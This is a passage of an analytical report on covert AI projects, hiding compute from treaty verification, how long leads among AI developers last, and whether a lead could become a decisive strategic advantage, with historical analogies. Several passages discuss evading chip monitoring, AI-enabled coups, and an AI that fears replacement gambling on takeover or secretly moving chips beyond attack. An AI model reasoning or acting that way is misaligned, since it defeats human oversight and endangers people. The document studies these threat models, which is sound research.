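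All of this applies to facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100e would still be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, a range they call very uncertain.

#### How much compute does a violation need?

Whether a small hidden site matters depends on what an agreement forbids. MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100e could reach that limit in three days, one with 1,000 in a month, and one with only 100 in less than ten months. Satellites therefore can't enforce such a low limit, which helps explain why the treaty would require monitoring of groups of chips as small as 16 H100s.

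Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. A 100-day run of that size would take about 290,000 H100e, and a site that large would be very hard to miss.

But better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs. If they keep improving at 2.8x a year, a model that takes 100,000 H100e to train today will take 10,000 in a little over two years and 1,000 in about four and a half. The necessary facility would shrink from one that is difficult to conceal to one that looks like an ordinary commercial building. At 10x a year, the same hundredfold reduction would take two years.

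### Chips without a known owner

Investigators can also track chips instead of looking for buildings. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only one, the Dutch company ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. This concentration makes new chips much easier to track than chips that customers already have.

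Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to estimate what share of existing chips investigators can trace. The data cover 20.2 million chips, apparently counted in H100 equivalents (H100e) rather than physical chips, since the number matches Epoch AI's estimate of total sales in H100e.

- Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them.
- It attributed another 1.12 million to China.
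- The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and to owners nobody has identified.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of the chips in the last two groups. They guess that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for, and they use this figure as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

A million H100e would be more than SpaceX's AI developer had at the end of 2025, but there is no reason to think that the missing chips are all in one place. Many probably belong to small companies that never had a reason to announce their purchases. A million isn't a firm upper limit, though, because a hidden government project could also use chips whose owners are known. These could come from companies the government controls, and could include some of the 1.12 million in China.

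Even when investigators know who owns a chip, they may not know where it is. Epoch AI has found the buildings that house only about 15% of the total, or 3 million chips. It searched public sources for likely sites, then confirmed the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. It looked only for large facilities that it could verify this way, so the other 85% of chips aren't necessarily hidden, but they could easily include some at a small secret site.

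Smuggling shows that large numbers of chips can reach owners who aren't supposed to have them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China through the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. Some of these chips may be among the missing million, and others may appear in the records under the name of their first buyer. Most are probably spread across many data centers doing ordinary commercial work, and a secret national project would still have to bring them together.

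Even the size of China's legal stock is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds estimates so varied that it urges the American government to monitor cloud providers. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identifies more than 750 exaFLOPS of projected computing capacity, well above official targets. It also finds that at least 88 of the 856 organizations involved had documented ties to the Chinese military, the defense industry or organizations under American sanctions. Strider sells this kind of intelligence, so it benefits if the threat appears large. Still, if outsiders can't agree on the total, they would have trouble noticing that a few hundred thousand H100e were missing from it.

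### Hiding work inside a known data center

It is hard to know what a data center is doing even when nobody is hiding it. Google's chips are among the best documented in the world, but the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's share of them is larger than the estimated number of missing chips.

An agreement between governments could reduce this uncertainty. Inspectors could install cameras, measure the power and network traffic of groups of chips, and repeat parts of a declared training run to check that the results match the records. Koopmanschap and Barten think this problem is solvable once all the chips are in monitored buildings, because inspectors who remained unsure could have the power turned off. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only whether the methods would work, not whether governments would accept them or how the United States and China would check each other's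 enforcement.

Without an agreement, a government has to rely on what its own agencies can learn. The American think tank IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor another country's AI compute without its cooperation. It also recommends building a fully verifiable data center, presumably to test inspection methods before a treaty depends on them.

### The hidden project in *AI 2040*

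The most detailed public estimate of what a government could hide comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. The two governments would have to find nearly all existing chips and move them to data centers that both can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the scenario, reports that the governments could probably find 98.5% of the chips. Most are in very large data centers, and the governments would be able to trace many of the others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

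The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments are competent. The 1.5% that Astral Codex Ten treats as possibly hidden is therefore close to a worst case. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100e, before counting the chance that someone discovers the project later.

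The scenario's hidden project has 500,000 H100e in early 2029, or 0.25% of the world's 200 million. About half of that total is used for AI research, so the hidden project has 0.5% as much research compute as the rest of the world. The median estimate is higher, but would still be only 0.75% of the total.

These small shares of the world's compute would be large shares of China's. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If the United States has 70% of the world total, China has between 4% and 5%. A project with 0.75% of the world's compute would need about a sixth of all the chips in China, and one with 1.4% would need almost a third. If China had 8% of the world's compute, as Davidson assumes it would just before the deal, the two projects would need about a tenth and a sixth of its chips. It would be hard to divert so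 many chips without taking them from companies that would notice.

Secrecy also makes a project much smaller. The open American project that Berg and Ho imagined would have 54 times as many chips as the hidden one in *AI 2040*. But the hidden project's 500,000 H100e could still do a training run of 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than three times as large as the run in the earlier example about copies. They could also run between 120,000 and 4 million copies of that example's 200-billion-parameter model.

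#### How long would it take to get ahead?

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculated that a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Estimates like this depend heavily on their assumptions, such as the group's rule of thumb that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

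Suppose an open project with a tenth of the world's 200 million H100e would need one year for an intelligence explosion. A hidden project with 500,000 H100e has a fortieth as much compute, so it would take 40^0.7 years, or about 13. Better algorithms can count as extra chips, so a tenfold gain in efficiency makes the explosion five times faster.

| Hidden project | With the same algorithms | With algorithms ten times better |
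| --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 H100e | 13 years | 2.6 years |
| 1.5 million H100e | 6 years | 1.2 years |

The table gives shorter times than the AI Futures Project's estimate, presumably because a real project would first have to develop AIs that can take over its research. The differences between the times are more informative than the times themselves. Tripling the number of hidden chips halves the time, but a tenfold improvement in algorithms shortens it much more, and the hidden project might get that improvement without any effort of its own.

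Plan A makes companies publish even the methods that regulators forbid, so a hidden project could read about a forbidden method and use it. In an ordinary race, published methods help everyone, so they don't bring a small project any closer to a large one. But if the large projects have to obey a limit and the small one doesn't, each published improvement helps the small project catch up with the large ones and then pass them.

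The AI Futures Project's plan distinguishes between methods that spread easily, such as a new neural network design, and those that don't, such as huge collections of training exercises or software written for particular hardware. Regulators would try to steer companies towards the second kind. One participant in the discussion of the plan believes that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. If so, a hidden project would gain less than the table suggests. If a tenfold improvement made it only about three times as efficient, the first project would still need about six years.

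Keeping new algorithms secret might not solve the problem either. Another participant proposed limiting advanced research to people with security clearances and placing Chinese officials in American labs and American officials in Chinese ones. Someone replied that both governments would then learn about any extremely efficient method. If the method ran on few enough chips to hide, each government could use it without the other knowing.

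#### Would a government risk it?

A commenter on the plan doubted that either country would try a covert project, because governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would also fear what they might build in secret. Others answered that each government could still gain power by going slightly over the agreed limit. They argued that a more frightened government would ask for a lower limit but would have the same reason to exceed it. The commenter replied that countries sometimes keep their promises even when they could gain by breaking them.

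The length of the project should also discourage cheating. The same commenter thought there was a more than 70% chance that spies would discover a hidden project in a world that had dismantled its chip industry, and that an attack would very likely follow. Even if the chance of discovery were only 10% each year, a project would have a 35% chance of staying secret for ten years. If leaked algorithms shortened the work to 2.6 years, that chance would rise to 76%.

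A hidden project that succeeded would still need factories, robots or weapons to turn its AI into military power. The commenter expected other countries to notice such a build-up and bomb it, unless the AI could invent something that needed almost no industry. Under Plan A, the project could skip much of the build-up because the world would already be full of legal data centers and robots. A secret AI might plan how to move a few percent of the legal chips out of reach of attack, and then run on them. The hidden chips would then have to produce only the plan and the better software.

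Fear of covert projects can affect policy even if none exist. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the researcher Zilan Qian describes an American debate in which people keep asking whether China has a secret advantage that benchmarks don't capture. Qian argues that much of the supposed evidence comes from mistaking ambitions for achievements, or resources for useful abilities. No benchmark can prove that a secret project doesn't exist, so a government that demands such proof will always have a reason not to slow down.

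### Models that companies keep to themselves

A company can get ahead in secret without hiding any chips. The best-known example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic announced in 2026 but restricted access to. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China that outsiders can't try the model, so the Chinese government would have to steal it to find out what it can do.

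Lohn added that the leading AI companies have a backlog of thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities. Until someone fixes them, they are valuable to anyone who wants to break into computers. A company could stockpile them in an ordinary office, and satellite images of its data centers would look the same.

Mythos was only partly secret, since the public knew it existed. OpenAI also kept a model partly secret when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026). Other mathematicians can check the proofs, but they can't find out how often the model failed, how much compute it used or what it can do outside mathematics. A company can make its model look more or less capable by choosing which results to publish.

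The public may not hear about some internal models until something goes wrong. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack used an internal OpenAI research model. If the agents had stayed within their test, outsiders might never have learned what they could do.

Companies normally have good reason to release their models, because they need revenue to pay for their chips. But the more useful AI becomes for AI research, the more a company might gain by keeping its best model for its own researchers. It could sell a weaker version, so that customers would still see steady progress, while using the better model to develop the next one.

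Secret use of a model could also be easier to hide than a data center. Hundreds of people may help to build and train a model, but only a few have to know what someone later uses it for, so most of the company's own staff might not know. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists exclusive access by a few people to powerful AI as one of the main ways a small group could seize power, and it covers concentration of access both between AI projects and within a single one.

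At the end of 2025, OpenAI had more than three times as many chips as the hidden project in *AI 2040*. Outsiders could estimate that number, but they had no comparable way to estimate how good OpenAI's unreleased models were. A government that wanted a secret AI project might therefore do better to work with a well-known company than to build a hidden site. The project would have far more chips, and nobody would wonder why the company needed them.

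## How large leads in AI are and how long they last

Since early 2024, the best released AI model has usually held its lead for only a few weeks. Epoch AI tracked which model scored highest on its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Starting with Claude 3 Opus, 17 models held the lead up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

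Epoch counted models rather than companies, and OpenAI often overtook its own models. According to the scores Epoch published with the count, OpenAI had the best model for all but about six weeks between September 2024 and June 2026. Google led for those weeks, about three each with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. So a developer can stay ahead for much longer than any one of its models.

Any gain counts as a change at the top, however small. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it scored 5 points more on Epoch's index than any other company's model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of it 47 days later. In a later edition of the index, Fable 5 leads by 0.8 points, because Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds tests and models. In both editions, Anthropic closed all or nearly all of the gap in less than seven weeks.

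### How far behind are the followers?

Companies mostly care about their nearest competitor, but governments also want to know when a new ability will be available to everyone. That happens when someone releases an open-weight model with that ability, since anyone can download its weights. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. The average had been three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

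For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the recalculations. This threshold is generous to open models, and the lag grows to six months if the open model's actual score must be higher. The average gap in capability was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), or more than six months of progress at the recent pace of 15 points a year.

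The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag in hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

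The gap between open and closed models may not stay narrow. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The next strong open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was still significantly below the newest closed models. The lag, measured in months, keeps growing until an open model matches the April models.

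#### Do benchmarks flatter the followers?

Steve Newman argues in Second Thoughts that Chinese models are further behind than the usual estimate of three to six months. They tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, and he puts the true lag at "8 months or so". He considers this enough to make a product uncompetitive and points out that even companies in China often use American models.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation got the same figure by testing. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had seen by then, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked equal to models only two months old. But CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes the company as saying in its text that it was about three to six months behind.

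The difference between public and non-public tests is large:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond, public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Translating programs into another language (PortBench, non-public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

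On CAISI's overall scale, if DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race, but it committed to its tests before it had the results. The table supports Newman, though it covers only one Chinese model. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, so its four-month figure is probably too low.

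### Cheaper training helps everyone

Followers can catch up with an old model even if nobody tells them anything, because training keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with two functions:

performance = A(H(dollars))

Over time, a given sum buys more computation, and developers get better performance from the same amount of computation. A fixed level of performance therefore costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But a fixed budget also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect. A developer with more money therefore builds better models while others are still catching up with its old ones.

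Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good algorithms. Its model scores 15 points lower by the formula for Epoch's index. If algorithmic efficiency improves 2.8x a year and neither developer adds chips, the follower reaches the leader's present score after 27 months. If both also quadruple their compute every year, it takes 11 months. In both cases the leader is still 15 points ahead by then.

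DeepSeek V4, for example, scores 149.7 on the index, almost the same as GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. Epoch estimates that V4 used about a seventh as much training compute as GPT-5, although Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores almost 12 points higher than V4, one day before V4 came out.

A leader loses this advantage if better performance stops being useful. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by training a better one, and everyone else can catch up. Pilz and colleagues add that a small advantage can be very valuable in direct competition, such as high-speed trading. A lead in AI might matter similarly in hacking, where the defender has to find a flaw before the attacker does.

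### How knowledge and models spread

The calculation with a tenth of the compute assumed that both developers had the same algorithms. Developers used to publish many of their algorithms. OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Chinese developers still publish many of their advances, according to Newman, so the leaders can learn from the followers while keeping their own methods secret.

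Pilz and colleagues think that as publication declined, staff who changed companies became the main way for efficiency improvements to spread. Even without taking any files, a researcher who knows which of ten promising ideas worked saves a new employer from testing the other nine. This matters because developers use most of their research compute for experiments. The knowledge saves much less if the method needs a very large cluster that the new employer doesn't have.

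A follower can also learn from the leader's product through distillation, which means sending the leader's model many questions or tasks and training its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce good answers independently. Newman thinks Chinese developers get a lot of help from distillation and from seeing which kinds of work American models succeed at. He suggests that progress in China might slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down.

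DeepSeek apparently matched GPT-5 eight and a half months later with a seventh of the training compute. If algorithms improved 2.8x a year, the compute needed should only have halved in that time, and even at 10x a year it would have fallen to a fifth. Distillation could account for part of the difference, but so could an error in the estimate of GPT-5's compute.

Distillation probably works best on the kinds of tasks the follower collected answers for. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models at exploiting software flaws. A model trained on good answers to common questions could do well on familiar benchmarks and still fail at long, unfamiliar tasks. That would also explain the pattern in CAISI's results, although CAISI didn't test this explanation.

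Theft can remove a lead in model quality almost at once. A thief who copies the file containing a model's weights gets all of the model's abilities, including any its developer has kept secret. The thief still needs chips to run the model. If the United States has 16 times as much computing power as China, a stolen model would give China equally good AI workers but far fewer of them. To keep up, the thief would also have to steal the next model or learn how to train it, because the weights don't contain the training methods.

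### Four months or 5 points?

Most estimates of leads are in months, but what a lead allows its holder to do depends on capability. The conversion is:

lead in points = points of progress per year × lead in years

At 15 points a year, four months of progress is 5 points. If AI sped up research enough to make progress ten times faster, four months would bring 50 points, more than the roughly 35 points gained from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro.

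| Pace of progress | Value of a four-month lead | Time needed to make up 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 points a year | 5 points | 4 months |
| 45 points a year | 15 points | 6 weeks |
| 150 points a year | 50 points | 12 days |

The last two columns give opposite impressions of what happens when progress speeds up, and which one applies depends on who speeds up. If every developer can buy the same AI researchers, they all speed up together. A developer that is 5 points behind stays 5 points behind, but that gap soon amounts to only 12 days.

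Now suppose each developer has to build its own AI researchers, which start to speed up progress once they reach a certain score. The leader reaches that score first and begins to improve at 150 points a year. The follower, still improving at 15 points a year, takes another four months to get there, and by then the leader is 50 points ahead. An ordinary lead of 5 points has grown tenfold, even though the leader did nothing to slow its rival.

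Nobody knows what 50 points would mean in practice, because a model's usefulness doesn't rise in step with its score.

### Kokotajlo's slow-takeoff argument

A lead that grows in this way could be dangerous even if AI never makes a sudden jump. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, started from Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would still become able to take over the world. His argument has three steps.

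1. Since the Industrial Revolution, being 30 years ahead of the rest of the world would often have been enough for a great power to conquer it.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years should be enough.
3. Technology companies often have leads of this length, and an AI project could keep one for several years.

The usual objection to the third step is that one project can't innovate faster than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo replied that a project can be ahead without doing so. In his model, each project decides whether to publish its discoveries or keep them private. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the most private discoveries is ahead, even if it makes only a small share of all discoveries. Its larger stock of ideas also helps it find new ones faster.

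He described a leader that starts a year ahead and still has a six-month lead halfway through the takeoff. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but multiplying six months by 10 to 100 gives only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be 60 times faster for six months to equal the 30 years in his first step.

#### The mistake he found

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later withdrew his main argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 300 private ideas and its rivals find 100 a year, it is three years ahead. If the rivals speed up to 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas put it less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000.

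How much a lead shrinks depends on how much of the progress is public. If every project keeps everything secret, they all follow the same path at different times, so a project that starts three years ahead stays three years ahead. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals get those ideas too. The leader's stock of private ideas then grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo concluded that a widely shared takeoff makes a decisive advantage unlikely, nearly the opposite of what he had argued in 2019.

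The same distinction applies to converting months to points, because four months can turn into 50 points only if the leader's progress is mostly its own. His correction is therefore a strong objection to the idea that any lead becomes decisive once progress is fast, but a weak one if a company automates its research and keeps the results to itself.

#### Leaks, coalitions and specialization

Secrets don't have to last as long if progress is faster. Kokotajlo thought spies and leaks would become only a little more effective during the takeoff, because people and institutions would work much as they do now. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades, while an AI company would have to guard one organization for a few years or months. A commenter on his review argued similarly that a secret kept for a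 fixed time is worth more when progress is faster. Kokotajlo agreed but wasn't sure this would outweigh the shrinking of leads.

Rivals could also unite against the leader and stop sharing their discoveries with it. Kokotajlo doubted that this would work well, because he thought AI research depended on a few talented people talking face to face. But it now also depends on enormous numbers of chips, which a coalition can pool more easily than talent. At the end of 2025, the next four developers together had about 2.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. Kokotajlo also replied that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. That is true by his definition, but he admitted that the description fits a broad coalition less well, and power divided among several companies or governments is much less alarming than power held by one.

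Other commenters doubted that everyone would be competing for the same lead. Projects start with different strengths, and each new field has easy discoveries that produce rapid progress at first. One project might get far ahead in a single important ability while another had a smaller advantage across many. The AI industry provides some support for this. Pilz and colleagues mention smaller models that outperformed GPT-4 in niches such as finance, and Newman says China focuses much of its effort on robots and factory automation. A general index wouldn't show a rival's advantage in such a field. But specialization doesn't protect the other projects if the leader specializes in AI research and can use it to catch up in their fields.

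In the review, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano also thought a major power could get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but didn't expect a company to do so. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight its government, because it could gain control of the government from within by using its better AI for lobbying and political campaigns. He guessed that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead.

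### If the leader keeps its AI for research

All 17 changes at the top of Epoch's index involved models that developers had released. When GPT-5.5 Pro took its 5-point lead in April 2026, Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview but was restricting access to it. OpenAI's lead may therefore have existed only among public models. If developers start reserving their best AI for research, the public ranking could keep changing every few weeks while one company got further ahead in private.

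Withholding a model would also remove some of the ways rivals have caught up. They couldn't distill it, see what it is good at, or use it to speed up their own research. Google DeepMind's engineers reportedly prefer Anthropic's Claude to Google's own tools, so Anthropic's released models have been speeding up a competitor's research.

Staff who change companies would bring less useful knowledge with them. If AIs made most of the discoveries, a departing researcher might not know many of the important ones, and those they did know would soon be out of date. If the researcher started the new job two months later, the field would have advanced by 2.5 points at today's pace, but by 25 at ten times that pace. Theft would lose less of its value, because a spy can copy a file in far less than two months. Rivals could also still make the same discoveries on their own. Independent discovery may be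 the main reason leads have been so short, since several companies have had similar methods and comparable amounts of compute.

Past turnover is more useful as a guide to how close the competitors would be when one of them first automated its research. Suppose the closest rival were seven weeks behind, a gap that would hardly matter today, and could not speed up until it had AI researchers of its own. Assuming a tenfold speed-up, the leader would be about 20 points ahead by the time the rival began to accelerate, which is as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

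The gap would stay at about 20 points while both companies improved at the faster pace. If the leader then ran out of easy improvements and slowed to the old pace, a rival with enough chips to follow the same path would be back within about 2 points seven weeks later. The leader would have to use its advantage before then, or use it to stop the rival from following.

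## What a decisive advantage is, and what past technological leads achieved

An actor has a "decisive strategic advantage", as Bostrom defines the term, when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). A company that was 20 points ahead for seven weeks could win a lot of customers, but it might not be able to win a war, and the world domination that the definition requires would be harder still.

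The other advantages can include money, allies and territory. How large they have to be depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. So no particular weapon or test score is a decisive advantage by itself.

### Market leads, military superiority and catastrophe

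An AI could dominate its market without giving anyone a decisive advantage. Grace notes in *Superintelligence 7* that all the copies of one AI might together do more valuable work than humanity, but still serve many owners with different goals. In the same post, Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread to many users. A technology is more useful the more widely people use it, so a small group normally gains most by selling or leasing it. Grace gives the example of a lone inventor of writing, who probably shouldn't have kept it secret to seize power.

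Military superiority comes closer to a decisive advantage, but a country that can defeat any single opponent may still lose to several together, or win a war and then fail to govern the people it has defeated. The EA Forum page suggests that a dominant power might have to be safe from every existing and future attack, which is much harder than being able to destroy its enemies.

An actor can also cause a catastrophe without being able to dominate others. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) defines a "major strategic advantage" as enough of an advantage "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". One of its examples is an AI that acts too early and kills hundreds of millions of people. If people then shut it down, it would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one.

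Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, says that an AI might turn against its creators without wanting to rule the world. It might only want more freedom to act, or protection against stronger AIs. Sotala lists hardware overhang among the routes to both a decisive advantage and a lesser one, so an overhang far too small to let an AI win could still let it do enormous damage.

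### Being able to dominate and choosing to

Bostrom asks separately whether a project will get a decisive advantage and whether it will use the advantage to form a "singleton", his word for a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all major problems of global coordination. A world government could be a singleton, and so could an AI that prevented wars but otherwise left people alone.

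Anyone thinking of taking over the world has to compare the gamble with what they already have. Suppose that domination is worth 1, destruction is worth 0, and the present situation is worth *v*. If the attempt can end only in domination or destruction, it is worth making only if:

chance of success > *v*

A government that is fairly content might put *v* at 0.8, so it would need a better than 80% chance. An AI that expects its developer to replace it might put *v* at 0.1 and accept very poor odds.

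A commenter on *Superintelligence 7* argues that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of world hegemony and a 50% chance of its own destruction, but that an AI that was not averse to risk might accept it. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton. Everyone who has held a technological lead so far has been human, so history is a better guide to whether such leads make domination possible than to whether an AI would attempt it.

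### How long earlier leads lasted

In the technology races that Bostrom compared, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. For example, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, about four months before the United States launched its own.

The same lead would be shorter in calendar time if technology advanced faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade, with the first atomic bomb falling on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. At that pace, the American nuclear monopoly would have lasted five months. Engineers might have built as many bombs in that time as they actually did in four years, but the president and Congress would have had far less time to decide what to do with them.

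### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons is the best-known technological lead with enormous military value. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says that experts and officials regularly compare the birth of nuclear weapons with the possible arrival of superintelligence. The monopoly lasted four years and six weeks. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, it began with the first American test on July 16, 1945, and ended with the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949.

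Dialogue Review argues that the United States could in theory have used this time to become an unchallengeable world government. But the country had very few bombs for most of that period. The table compares the Department of Energy's official count with estimates from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* by NRDC, an American environmental group.

| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC (end of year) |
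| --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The two counts may disagree less than they seem to. If the official figures are from the middle of each year, both series fit into one steady rise from 2 to 235 bombs. Even by the higher figures, the United States had no more than a few dozen bombs until 1948. Some of these existed only as parts, and in early 1947 the country probably had enough parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled.

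The bombs were also small by later standards. By the official count, the 50 bombs of 1948 had a combined yield of 1.25 megatons, an average of 25 kilotons each. Bombers had to carry them, because there were no long-range missiles yet. One commenter on *Superintelligence 7* points out that the Soviet Union had a fairly good air force and air defenses. In 1941 and 1942 it had lost much of its territory, army and industry to Germany and still recovered. The commenter guesses that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, and might have provoked it into overrunning the rest of Europe.

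Few people knew how small the arsenal was. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon said that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The government did not release the figures for these years until 1993, according to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Federation of American Scientists). Secrecy hid how weak the leader was. A company or government with a secret AI might benefit in the same way if rivals overestimated what it could do.

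#### Could the United States have dominated?

The small stockpile was partly a choice. The United States built only 4 bombs in 1947 but 123 in 1949, so it might have had a large arsenal much earlier if it had wanted one badly enough. Another commenter thinks the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and built more before the Soviet Union recovered.

According to Dialogue Review, there was serious discussion of building up the American nuclear arsenal and then threatening a first strike. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* mentions that the mathematician John von Neumann recommended pursuing a decisive advantage. The United States instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed all nuclear technology under an international organization. Despite the American monopoly, the Soviet Union refused even this shared form of control because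 communist countries could be outvoted in the United Nations.

The American government also didn't know how much time it had. According to Asterisk, the question of when other countries would get the bomb was a crucial influence on policy. A government that expects to be the only nuclear power for twenty years has little reason to attack now, and if its monopoly lasts only four, it may find out too late to act.

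The American nuclear monopoly shows that four years with a uniquely powerful weapon don't automatically lead to world domination. It is weaker evidence that domination was impossible, because nobody tried. Grace notes that even if the country had succeeded, any small group inside it would have found it hard to take control. An AI company hoping to take control would first have to deal with its own government.

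The comparison also leaves out that AI could help design its successors. Atomic bombs couldn't, so having the first ones did little to help the United States stay ahead in research. An AI lead could widen by itself if the leader's AI did research that its rivals' AI couldn't. An early lead in AI could therefore matter more than the American experience suggests, as long as the leader kept the results to itself.

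The United States did gain influence. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) calls that influence unparalleled, but adds that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever before.

### Small forces that conquered empires

The nuclear monopoly gave the world's richest country a large technological lead. Kokotajlo looks at cases where the conquerors were few and far from home, and argues that small forces can sometimes take over large parts of the world without an overwhelming technological advantage.

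| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Aztec Empire | Inca Empire | Ports around the Indian Ocean |
| Period | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 | 1506–1513 |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local help | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | Some Inca generals | Allies from local conflicts |
| Epidemic | During the war | Already under way | Played no part |

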